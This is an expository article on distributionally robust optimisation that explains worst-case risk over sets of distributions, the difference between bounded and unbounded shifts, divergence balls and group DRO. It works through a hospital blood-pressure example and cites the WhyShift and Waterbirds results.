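# Distributionally robust optimisation: protecting a model against bounded and unbounded distribution shifts

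## Worst-case risk and the set of distributions it is taken over

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a model or decision when the probability distribution of future data is not known exactly. Ordinary training fits a model to the available data, which works well as long as new data are similar. DRO instead takes a set of possible distributions and seeks the model whose worst performance over that set is as good as possible.

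Models often need protection against distribution shift. New data may come from a later date, another place or a different measuring device, as Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) note in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. The shifts a DRO method protects against depend on which distributions its set contains. Some sets allow shifts of any size and others limit the size, and this choice affects both the protection available and the accuracy a user gives up for it on ordinary data.

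### Risk, shift and the min-max problem

Take a model with parameters β that predicts an outcome Y from inputs X, and a loss function ℓ that scores each prediction, for instance by its squared error. The risk of the model under a distribution P is its expected loss there:

R(β; P) = E_P[ ℓ(β; X, Y) ]

Nobody can minimise the risk under the training distribution P_train directly, because P_train itself is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over the n training examples in its place:

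min over β of (1/n) · [ ℓ(β; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(β; xₙ, yₙ) ]

For a linear model with squared loss, ERM is ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way of fitting a regression line.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish two reasons such a model can perform poorly in use. The first is overfitting, where ERM fits accidents of the sample because it has too few examples. The second is distribution shift, where the new data follow a distribution P_test that differs from P_train. More training data from P_train will cure overfitting but won't address shift. A model with very low risk under P_train can still have a far higher risk under P_test than another model of the same form would.

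Data often come from several environments, meaning sources with their own distributions, such as hospitals or periods. The environment in which a model will eventually work may be none of those in the training data. DRO handles this by writing down an uncertainty set U, a set of distributions that the modeller wants to guard against. The robust risk of a model is the largest risk it has anywhere in U:

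R_rob(β; U) = sup over P in U of R(β; P)

Here "sup" is the supremum, in effect the maximum. The robust predictor is the model with the smallest robust risk, so finding it means solving a min-max problem:

min over β of sup over P in U of E_P[ ℓ(β; X, Y) ]

One can read this as a game. The modeller picks β, and an imaginary opponent who has seen β then picks the distribution in U that hurts it most. (Terminology varies between fields. Operations researchers usually write "ambiguity set" for U, and Kostin and colleagues write "robustness set".)

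Kostin and colleagues note that someone who can estimate how probable the various test distributions are can aim for good performance on a typical one rather than the worst one. The min-max problem is for situations where no such probabilities are available, or where a single bad failure matters more than the average, as in safety-critical uses.

### Why a larger set cannot give a better guarantee

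It is tempting to put everything into U, just to be safe. The cost of doing so follows from the definition. Suppose that V contains every distribution in U and possibly more. For any fixed β, the supremum over V runs over all the distributions in U as well, so

R_rob(β; U) ≤ R_rob(β; V)

Now let β_V be the best model for V. Its robust risk over U is at most its robust risk over V, and the best model for U does at least as well over U as β_V does. Hence

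min over β of R_rob(β; U) ≤ min over β of R_rob(β; V)

Enlarging the set can therefore only raise the smallest achievable robust risk or leave it unchanged. The guarantee covers more distributions, but its bound on the risk under each may be higher. With unlimited data, ERM reaches the lowest risk that any model of the given form can have under P_train, so a robust predictor can at best match it when no shift occurs.

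Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) observe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO reduces to ordinary expected-loss minimisation when the set contains only the true distribution. If the set instead contains every distribution on the possible data values, only the single worst value counts. Such a set is useless for regression with squared loss and unbounded data, because for any β some distribution makes the error as large as one likes. Every model then has infinite robust risk, and the min-max problem cannot rank them. A usable set needs some assumption about what stays the same.

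### Where the idea comes from

The worst-case rule is older than DRO. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 as the maximin rule, which chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule uses no probabilities, so someone who follows it and minds getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella will carry one whenever rain is possible, however unlikely.

Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, instead minimised expected loss under a distribution assumed to be known. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes stochastic programming as the theoretical basis of ERM. It says the field's main weakness is that practitioners rarely know the distribution precisely and the solutions can be sensitive to errors in it.

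Herbert Scarf combined the two ideas in 1958 in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which is about how much stock to buy to meet future demand. Scarf supposed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. The seller then orders the quantity that maximises the lowest expected profit over all demand distributions with that mean and variance. This problem has all the parts of DRO: a decision, an expectation, and a worst case over a set of distributions.

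Robust optimisation came later, with Soyster in 1973, and again did without probabilities. It selects the decision with the best worst-case outcome over a set of possible values for the unknown quantities. Researchers neglected it for a long time, then revived it in the late 1990s. Kuhn and colleagues report the standard complaint that it treats every value in the set alike and so can be too conservative for practical use. DRO also considers the worst case, but over a set of distributions, so it can use partial knowledge about what is likely. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the name "distributionally robust optimisation" became dominant after Delage and Ye used it in 2010.

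Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so Scarf's kind of set stays large no matter how much data the seller collects. From 2013 on, researchers increasingly turned to sets that contain all distributions within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, typically that of the observed data. The radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the modeller has to choose it and can choose badly.

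Economists and psychologists offer another argument for worst-case criteria. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on an urn whose mix they do not know, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. Kuhn and colleagues treat this aversion to unknown probabilities as support for DRO. Although the aversion is good evidence about how people choose, it is rather weak evidence about how anyone should train a model. The lack of usable probabilities seems a better reason to adopt a worst-case criterion.

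### Contamination before the decision, shift after it

"Robust" has an older meaning in statistics, and confusing the two meanings can lead to exactly the wrong method. Classical robust statistics deals with data that are already corrupted. In the model Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other distribution with probability ε. The statistician wants to learn about the true distribution despite the bad observations. The ordinary average fails at this because a single sufficiently extreme value can shift it by any amount.

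Blanchet and colleagues locate the difference in the order of events. In robust statistics the contamination happens before the statistician decides, and future data will be clean. The statistician can therefore try to undo the damage, by looking among the plausible clean distributions near the sample for one that the model fits well. If C is that set of candidates, the problem has two minimisations:

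min over β of min over Q in C of E_Q[ ℓ(β; X, Y) ]

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the distribution changes after the decision, when nobody can correct for it, so the inner problem is a maximum instead of a minimum. This makes DRO pessimistic about the distributions near the data, whereas the approach with an inner minimum is optimistic about them.

Suppose a model fits twenty of a thousand patient records very badly. If those twenty contain typing errors, they should get less weight, as in robust statistics. If they come from a small clinic that will have far more patients next year, they should get more weight, which a DRO method that reweights the data would give them. The size of the model's errors does not distinguish the two cases, so someone has to know where the records came from.

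DRO and robust statistics are formally connected. Bennouna, Van Parys and Chan (2025) compare DRO's sets with confidence sets, which contain the unknown distribution with a stated probability, in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*. They prove that under parametric assumptions, which restrict the unknown distribution to a family with a few free parameters, the DRO set is never larger than a confidence set built from Huber's optimal estimator. They attribute DRO's familiar conservatism to its use without such assumptions, not to the worst-case formulation itself.

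### A one-input example

A small linear model makes it possible to compare different sets number by number. It is the simplest case of the model that Kostin and colleagues study, with a single input:

X = A + η

Y = β* X + ξ, with β* = 1

The causal coefficient β* is the effect of the input on the outcome. It stays the same when someone changes the input from outside. The noise terms η and ξ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, Var η = 1, Var ξ = 2 and covariance 1. Their joint distribution is the same in every environment. Only the shift A differs, and it is independent of the noise. The training data come from one unshifted environment (A = 0) and two shifted ones (A = −1 and A = +1).

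For example, let X be a patient's blood pressure and Y later organ damage, both on some standardised scale, and let the environments be hospitals. Kidney disease is a hidden confounder because it raises both pressure and damage but is missing from the records, and this is why η and ξ have a positive covariance. A saltier local diet would be a shift A, which raises damage only by raising pressure.

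A model with slope β predicts βX. Its error is

Y − βX = (1 − β)X + ξ = (1 − β)(A + η) + ξ

In the unshifted environment A vanishes, and squaring and averaging gives the risk

(1 − β)² · Var η + 2(1 − β) · Cov(η, ξ) + Var ξ = (1 − β)² + 2(1 − β) + 2 = (β − 2)² + 1

The risk is lowest at β = 2, where it equals 1. With plenty of unshifted data, ERM therefore gives a slope of 2, twice the causal coefficient.

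The slope exceeds β* because a high X predicts more damage for two reasons. A patient whose pressure is one unit above average will have about one unit more damage from the pressure itself. The patient is also more likely to have kidney disease, and that higher probability adds another unit of damage on average. The slope of 2 includes both effects, so its forecasts are correct for this hospital. But if diet raises everyone's pressure by one unit, the forecast rises by two units while damage rises by only one, because the change in diet hasn't caused any kidney disease.

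For a general shift, the independence of A from the noise adds one term to the risk:

R(β) = (β − 2)² + 1 + (β − 1)² · E[A²]

Slope 2 has risk 1 + E[A²], which is 2 in each of the shifted training hospitals and 10 in a hospital with A = 3. Slope 1 has risk 2 in every hospital.

The shift changes the expected damage at a given reading as well as the spread of X. In a hospital with shift a, patients with X = x have average damage 2x − a. Within each hospital the points scatter around a line of slope 2, but the three hospital averages, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), lie on a line of slope 1.

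### Infinite and finite robustness

Kostin and colleagues use the term infinite robustness for protection against input shifts of arbitrary direction and strength. The direction of a shift is the combination of inputs that moves, and its strength is how far it moves. With one input there is only one direction, and infinite robustness means that A may be arbitrarily large. The term (β − 1)² · E[A²] then grows without limit for any slope other than 1, so the robust risk is unbounded and only the causal coefficient remains a candidate. In general, infinite robustness requires knowing β*, and Kostin and colleagues add that learning β* takes a number of environments proportional to the number of inputs.

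Finite robustness protects a model only against shifts up to a stated strength, in exchange for better prediction when shifts are small. In the example, one might assume that E[A²] is at most M. The robust risk is then the formula above with M in place of E[A²]. Raising M raises the robust risk of every slope except slope 1, which is consistent with the argument about larger sets. The best slope lies between 1 and 2.

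Kostin and colleagues compare frameworks and ask which kinds of analysis can account for bounded shifts. In that comparison, they use "DRO" only for optimisation over sets of distributions that form a ball around the training distribution under some measure of distance.

| Framework | What the set contains | Accounts for bounded shifts? | Allows for training data that leave β* partly undetermined? |
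|---|---|---|---|
| DRO in the narrow sense | All distributions within a given distance of the training distribution | Yes | Not applicable |
| Infinite robustness | Input shifts of any direction and strength | No | No |
| Finite robustness | Input shifts up to a given strength, in directions that training showed | Yes | Yes |
| Partially identified robustness (their own proposal) | Bounded input shifts, including some in new directions | Yes | Yes |

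The "No" for infinite robustness under bounded shifts means that the approach cannot use the knowledge that shifts are small. Slope 1 has a risk of 2 whatever the size of the shift. Plain ERM, with slope 2, has a lower risk whenever E[A²] is below 1, and its risk falls to 1 when there is no shift. Kostin and colleagues argue for the finite approach because they regard shifts of arbitrary direction and strength as unrealistic in real data. But that approach depends on setting the cap high enough, since a model chosen on the assumption that shifts stay below 1 would do badly at a hospital where A = 3.

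Even infinite robustness does not protect against every shift, because the model holds β* and the noise distribution fixed. A new treatment that directly reduces organ damage, or a hospital where kidney disease is far more common, changes Y or the confounder, not just the input. Such shifts lie outside the set at any strength, and Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that under them ERM can outperform methods that aim for infinite robustness.

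## Deciding which shifts the set must contain

In the hospital example, a set that holds the causal coefficient and the noise fixed can include a saltier diet but not a new treatment that reduces damage directly. The modeller therefore has to write down what may change between training and use, and what will stay the same, before choosing a set.

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome factors in two ways:

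P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given inputs. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, give the example of a heart disease study whose participants are mostly middle-aged and older men. The general population has more women and young people, but a patient with given characteristics may well have the same risk in both. A sufficiently flexible model with data on every kind of patient would not need to change, but a straight line fitted to a curved relation would, because the best-fitting line depends on which patients are most common.

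Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose that 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 30%. In an epidemic where 30% have flu, that probability rises to 77%, although the fever rates in both groups are unchanged.

The relation P(Y | X) can also change for other reasons. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points in Puerto Rico, mainly because people there had different chances of earning that much from Californians with the same recorded characteristics.

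Finally, the mix of subpopulations can change while each subpopulation stays the same. Suppose a model has a risk of 4 at one clinic and 1 everywhere else. If the clinic has 5% of the patients, the overall risk is 1.15. If its share grows to 40%, the overall risk rises to 2.2.

These kinds of shift overlap. A changed mix of clinics is a covariate shift if the clinic is one of the model's inputs, but it can change P(Y | X) if the clinic is missing from the records. The diet shift from the previous section changes both P(X) and P(Y | X), because it moves the readings and lowers the average damage at a given reading by the amount a. P(Y | X) can therefore change even when the causal mechanism is stable.

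### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Sutter and colleagues remark, without proof, that learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift is in general hopeless. An example with two distributions is enough to show why.

Suppose that the readings at a new hospital are −1 and +1, equally often. In one possible world the damage there equals cX, and in another it equals −cX, for some number c. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same model f. Its risks in the two worlds are

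E[(f(X) − cX)²] and E[(f(X) + cX)²]

Because X² = 1, the risks in the two worlds add up to 2 · E[f(X)²] + 2c², so at least one of them is c² or more. The best protection is to predict zero for everyone, which has risk c² in both worlds. Someone who knew which world they were in could predict without error. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no predictor can guarantee a finite risk.

More training data would not help, because the two worlds agree on all of it. Nor would unlabelled readings from the new hospital, which have the same distribution in both. What does help is an assumption that connects the hospital to the training data. If P(Y | X) is the same as in training, for instance, the data can rule out at least one of the worlds. (A model may still do well at a new hospital without any such assumption. The modeller just has no grounds for promising it.)

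Modellers often have partial knowledge of the shift. In the heart disease example, Sutter and colleagues suppose that the average age in the population lies between 40 and 45. They pick the distribution that satisfies this condition and is closest to the training distribution in relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They then take the worst case over nearby distributions that also satisfy the condition. They use the same method for a recession in which a firm knows only that average demand will fall by at least some percentage.

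The closest distribution is a reweighted version of the training data in which a patient's weight depends only on age. If age is one of the inputs, this reweighting leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But the average age is no evidence that P(Y | X) will stay the same, so the modeller needs a separate reason to believe it.

### What the inputs can reveal

A model's inputs are usually available before the outcomes it predicts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model performed much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign, but the company found this out only months later, when it could see who had left. It could have compared the new customers' inputs with those of earlier customers much sooner.

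The simplest comparison is between averages, which *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes as the standard way to analyse a shift in tabular data. In the hospital example, the average readings are −1, 0 and +1, which gives the strength of each shift. With several inputs, the differences between averages also give the directions of the shifts. But averages miss changes in spread or correlation. The same paper proposes a richer description that maps each point in the old data to a point in the new data.

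Unlabelled inputs from the target can also bound the shift. Where these are available, Kostin and colleagues suggest using the second moment of the target inputs as the cap on the shift. With one input this means using E[X²] as the cap on E[A²]. The cap is safe but loose, because in the example

E[X²] = E[A²] + Var η = E[A²] + 1

A modeller with data from the unshifted hospital can estimate Var η there and subtract it. If the readings at the target have a mean square of 1.5, the cap drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The largest risk of slope 2 then falls from 2.5 to 1.5, which matters for the choice of model because slope 1 has risk 2 in either case. The subtraction relies on the noise being the same at the target, which would be false if, say, kidney disease made readings more variable there.

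### Splitting a drop in performance

Checking whether P(Y | X) has changed requires some outcomes from the target as well as inputs. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), a method for cases where there is enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but not enough to train a new one.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the target, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss under each among cases with inputs x. One can compare these two functions only at inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S of inputs, with density proportional to

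p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the input densities under P and Q. It is high only where both densities are high. The increase in risk from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the part due to inputs that are harder for the model and were already present in training;
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], the part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome;
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the part due to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

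The analyst has no sample from S but can approximate one by reweighting the training and target cases. This requires a classifier trained to tell target inputs from training inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from the target, a training case with that input gets weight c and a target case with that input gets weight 1 − c, so cases that are easy to classify correctly get little weight.

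The remedy to try depends on which term is large, as Cai and colleagues show with models that predict employment from census data. When the training data over-represented people up to 25, the first term was large, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. The third term dominated when the training data contained nobody older than 25. Reweighting cannot add missing cases, so they trained a new model on more people of all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

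In a third test, Cai and colleagues removed education from the inputs and applied a model trained in West Virginia to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to the second term. Putting education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They knew which variable was missing because they had removed it. An ordinary analyst would learn only that the relation had changed and would have to guess why.

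The method can also look for label shift, if one compares cases with the same outcome instead of the same inputs.

DISDE describes a statistical relation, which need not match the mechanism behind it. For the slope-2 model, the average loss at every reading is 1 in the unshifted hospital and 1 + a² in a hospital with diet shift a. The terms for inputs are therefore zero, and DISDE attributes the whole increase of a² to a changed relation, even though the diet acted only on the input. A treatment that lowered everyone's damage by a would give the same result. The readings differ, however, because their average moves by a under the diet and does not move under the treatment. The modeller should look at the inputs as well as the decomposition, because slope 1 keeps its risk of 2 under the diet but has a risk of 2 + a² under the treatment.

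### Which shifts occur in practice

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic, in a benchmark called WhyShift. They highlighted seven pairs of training and target data:

| Training data → target | Outcome | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% |
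| California → Puerto Rico | Income of at least $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger → older Californians | Income of at least $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by resampling, because strong covariate shifts were hard to find among the natural ones. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation between inputs and label accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.) These pairs were selected for large falls and come only from economics and transport, so the figure may not carry over to medicine. But the likely cause seems general. Liu and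 colleagues suspect missing variables, and tabular records often lack variables that help determine the label, whereas an image usually contains most of them.

The Puerto Rican case supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the relation differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management and education, guessed that language mattered, and added English proficiency to the inputs. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota.

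Liu and colleagues also compared 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and the ranking changed from pair to pair. DRO methods did well on some pairs and poorly on others, and their results depended heavily on their settings. In the Puerto Rican case, choosing the settings with data from the target improved DRO's results notably. Liu and colleagues conclude that better data can help more than a different algorithm, which is a reason to look for a missing variable before putting much effort into the set. Newer tools may make this search easier. For example, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) proposes SGShift, which traces such a drop to a small number of inputs.

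### From information to a set

| What the modeller knows | Set it justifies | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Size: the target lies within some distance of the training distribution | A ball around the training distribution | Anything beyond the radius |
| An average, such as mean age | All distributions with that average, usually limited further by a distance | Targets with a different average |
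| Groups: which subpopulations exist, but not their future shares | All mixtures of the groups | New groups and changes within a group |
| Direction and maximum strength of input shifts, with a stable mechanism | Bounded input shifts in those directions | Other directions and stronger shifts |
| A stable mechanism, but no limit on input shifts | Input shifts of any size | Direct changes to the outcome or a hidden confounder |
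| Nothing | No useful set | Not applicable |

Several rows require a bound, and a modeller can defend one only with evidence about the target. The best evidence is unlabelled inputs from where the model will be used, although they bound only input shifts and may be out of date a year later. Physical limits, such as the range of a measuring device, can also support a bound. A long record of similar environments is weaker evidence, because it helps only if the next environment resembles the earlier ones.

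A few training environments are not enough to determine which shifts the set must contain. In the hospital example, the data from the three hospitals don't rule out a fourth with a shift of 3. A bound on changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes is equally hard to defend without any outcomes from the target, as the two-world example shows.

A modeller who cannot defend a bound but trusts the mechanism can still use slope 1. If the modeller does not trust the mechanism either, collecting labelled cases from the target is probably better than enlarging the set. In the Puerto Rican case, Liu and colleagues added just 250 labelled cases to the training data. These helped more when they came from the part of the population where the relation had changed most than when they were sampled at random.

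## Sets that reweight the training data: divergence balls and groups

The ball from the previous section contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. If an f-divergence measures that distance, the ball contains only reweighted versions of the training data, as does the set of mixtures of known groups. Reweighting makes some cases count for more and others for less, but it adds no new cases.

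### Balls defined by a divergence

Let P be the training distribution and Q a reweighted version of it. The weight w of a case is its density under Q divided by its density under P, so a case with w = 3 is three times as common under Q. Weights are never negative, and they average 1 under P. An f-divergence measures how far they are from being 1 everywhere:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(w) ]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Two such balls are especially common, and a related set caps each weight directly:

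| Set | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball | ½ · E_P[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | E_P[w · log w] ≤ ρ |
| CVaR set | w ≤ 1/α for every case |

When the cap is 1/α, Q describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the training distribution, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The worst-case risk over this set is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.05, the set covers any clinic that treats at least 5% of the patients, even if the records don't show which clinic each patient attended.

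CVaR does not require knowing the clinics, but it is pessimistic because the hardest 5% of patients rarely all come from one clinic. If a model's errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the largest 5% of squared errors average about 5.6 times the overall mean by chance alone. The CVaR can therefore be much higher than the risk at any actual clinic.

### The worst case inside a ball

Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on a tenth of cases and 0 on the rest, so that its ordinary risk is 1. The worst distribution in a ball moves as much probability as it can to the bad tenth. If the bad cases have probability q under Q, their weight is q/0.1 and the weight of the others is (1 − q)/0.9. The chi-squared divergence then comes to (q − 0.1)²/0.18. Setting this equal to ρ gives the largest q that the ball allows, up to a maximum of 1:

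q = 0.1 + 0.3 · √(2ρ)

The worst-case mean is 10q, or 1 + 3 · √(2ρ), until q reaches 1.

| Radius ρ | Probability of a bad case | Worst-case mean | 1 + 3 · √(2ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 7 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 10 | 13 |

The 1 and the 3 in the formula are the mean and the standard deviation of the loss. The same pattern holds for other losses. Write m for the mean of ℓ under P and SD for its standard deviation. Because w − 1 averages zero,

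E_Q[ℓ] − m = E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − m)] ≤ √(2ρ) · SD

where the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combined with the limit on E_P[(w − 1)²]. Equality requires the weights w = 1 + √(2ρ) · (ℓ − m)/SD. These are legitimate as long as none of them is negative, which in the example means as long as ρ ≤ 4.5.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used this result to reduce overfitting. A model whose loss varies a lot has an uncertain average on new data, so it makes sense to penalise the variation. But adding the standard deviation to the average loss usually makes the training problem non-convex and hard to solve, even when the loss is convex. The worst-case mean over a chi-squared ball stays convex and nearly equals the penalised loss. They let the radius shrink in proportion to 1/n, whereas protecting against distribution shift requires a fixed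 radius.

A second bound also covers the large radii at which some weights would turn negative. Pick any number t, and write (ℓ − t)₊ for the part of the loss above t, or zero if the loss is below it. Then

E_Q[ℓ] = t + E_P[w · (ℓ − t)] ≤ t + E_P[w · (ℓ − t)₊] ≤ t + √(1 + 2ρ) · √( E_P[(ℓ − t)₊²] )

The last step again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with E_P[w²] = 1 + E_P[(w − 1)²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ. The bound holds for every t, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is also a bound. That value equals the worst-case risk, as Duchi and Namkoong show for a wider family of divergences. This dual form of the problem replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over the single number t.

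In the example with ρ = 0.5, the best t is −2. The worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓ − t)₊, which is 12 for bad cases and 2 for the others. Rescaled to average 1, the weights are 4 and 2/3, so bad cases have probability 0.4 and the mean is 4, as before. At ρ = 8, the best t is 10, and the bound gives the correct value of 10 instead of 13. The dual form also shows that losses below t don't affect the objective, so training over a ball concentrates on the hard cases.

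The same radius gives different worst-case means in different balls. For this loss, a KL ball of radius 0.5 gives a worst-case mean of 4.95 instead of 4, and it already reaches 10 at ρ = 2.3. The CVaR is 4 at α = 0.25 and 10 at any α up to 0.1.

### Why an unlimited radius is not infinite robustness

In the example, enlarging the chi-squared ball beyond ρ = 4.5 does not increase the worst-case loss, because all the probability is already on the bad cases and no case in the data is worse. If a new kind of patient would cause a loss of 50, no radius will give that patient any probability.

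The same limit applies to any sample. With n different training cases, the distribution that puts all its probability on one of them has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)/2 from the sample. A ball of that radius contains every possible reweighting, so a model's robust risk is its largest loss on any training case. Reweighting cannot provide infinite robustness, which would also have to cover readings that nobody has yet recorded.

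### A slope that stays at 2

Divergence balls can fail to help even when they contain the shift in question. Take the unshifted hospital from the running example, where the error of a model with slope β is (1 − β)η + ξ. It is Gaussian with mean zero and variance (β − 2)² + 1, so the loss is

ℓ = [(β − 2)² + 1] · Z²

where Z is a standard normal variable. Changing the slope rescales the whole loss distribution and leaves its shape alone. The worst-case mean is therefore the ordinary risk times a constant c, which depends on the type of ball and its radius but not on β. For a chi-squared ball with ρ ≤ 1, the standard-deviation formula gives c = 1 + 2√ρ, because Z² has variance 2.

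| Slope | Ordinary risk | Worst case at ρ = 0.25 | Worst case at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (OLS) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A slope of 2 is best at every finite radius. Duchi and Namkoong prove more generally that OLS minimises the worst-case risk for every f-divergence if the inputs and the outcome are jointly Gaussian with mean zero.

In the example, a hospital with diet shift a has a KL divergence of a² from the unshifted one, so a KL ball of radius 9 contains the hospital with A = 3, where slope 1 does much better than slope 2. But the ball also contains distributions with much larger noise, and these determine the worst case. The robust risk over the whole ball is about 22 for slope 2 and about 44 for slope 1. The guarantee for slope 2 is true, but it is so loose that diet shifts have no influence on the choice of slope. A modeller who expects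 diet shifts needs a set that contains them and excludes most other distributions.

Balls do change the model when the training data already contain a minority of cases in which the inputs relate differently to the outcome. In one simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, the effect of the first of five inputs was larger by 1 in the 5% of cases where that input was highest. ERM fits the majority, whereas the model with the smallest worst-case risk across the two kinds of case would add half of the extra effect to that input's coefficient. Duchi and Namkoong's method needed no labels for the minority cases. As they raised the ball's radius, the 90th percentile of the loss fell, while the average loss rose slightly.

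Larger balls also need more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the gap to the best achievable worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for the chi-squared ball, and that no method can do better in general. For one larger ball in the same family, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as many cases instead of four. Their upper bounds do not cover some simple model classes, such as classifiers that label everything inside an interval as positive. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, prove bounds that can apply to such classes, but with a slower rate.

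### Groups as the unit of reweighting

A modeller who knows which subpopulations matter can give all cases in a group the same weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed this approach for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group DRO, uses the set of all mixtures of m known groups:

U = { q₁P₁ + … + q_m P_m : each q_g ≥ 0 and all of them sum to 1 }

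The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest risk, and the robust risk equals that group's risk.

Their Waterbirds dataset, which has become a standard test, shows how this set differs from a ball. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to name the type of bird. In about 95% of the training images of each type, the background matches the bird, so a model can do well by looking at the background. *SAGE* (2026) lists the sizes of the four groups:

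| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Putting all the probability on waterbirds on land gives each of those 56 images a weight of about 86. A chi-squared ball would need a radius of 42 to contain this distribution. A ball that large also contains the uniform distribution over any other 56 images, including the 56 hardest, whatever they show. Group DRO's set contains the same extreme shift but far fewer other distributions. However, group DRO requires a background label for every training image.

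Training alternates between the weights and the model. At each step the algorithm draws a group and a case from it, then

1. multiplies the weight of that group by exp(s · loss), where s is a small step size;
2. rescales all group weights so that they sum to 1;
3. adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the case, by an amount proportional to the weight of its group.

A group with high losses gains weight, and so influences the model more, until its losses fall. Sagawa and colleagues report that training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that, for convex losses, the worst-case risk of the average of the models produced over T steps approaches the lowest achievable at a rate of 1/√T. They also found that an earlier method, which always trained on the group with the highest current loss, was unstable in some settings.

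The three hospitals of the running example can serve as groups. With slope β, the unshifted hospital has risk (β − 2)² + 1 and each shifted hospital has risk (β − 2)² + 1 + (β − 1)². The shifted hospitals' risk is always at least as high as the unshifted one's, so group DRO minimises the shifted risk, which gives a slope of 1.5. At that slope, the risk is 1.5 for each shifted hospital and 1.25 for the unshifted one.

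ERM on the pooled data does almost as well. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, it gives a slope of 1.6 and a largest risk of 1.52. Balancing the groups would change nothing, since they are already the same size. Reweighting would reach 1.5 only if the unshifted hospital had a weight of zero. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist under mild conditions when the loss is convex in the parameters. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, such weights may not exist.

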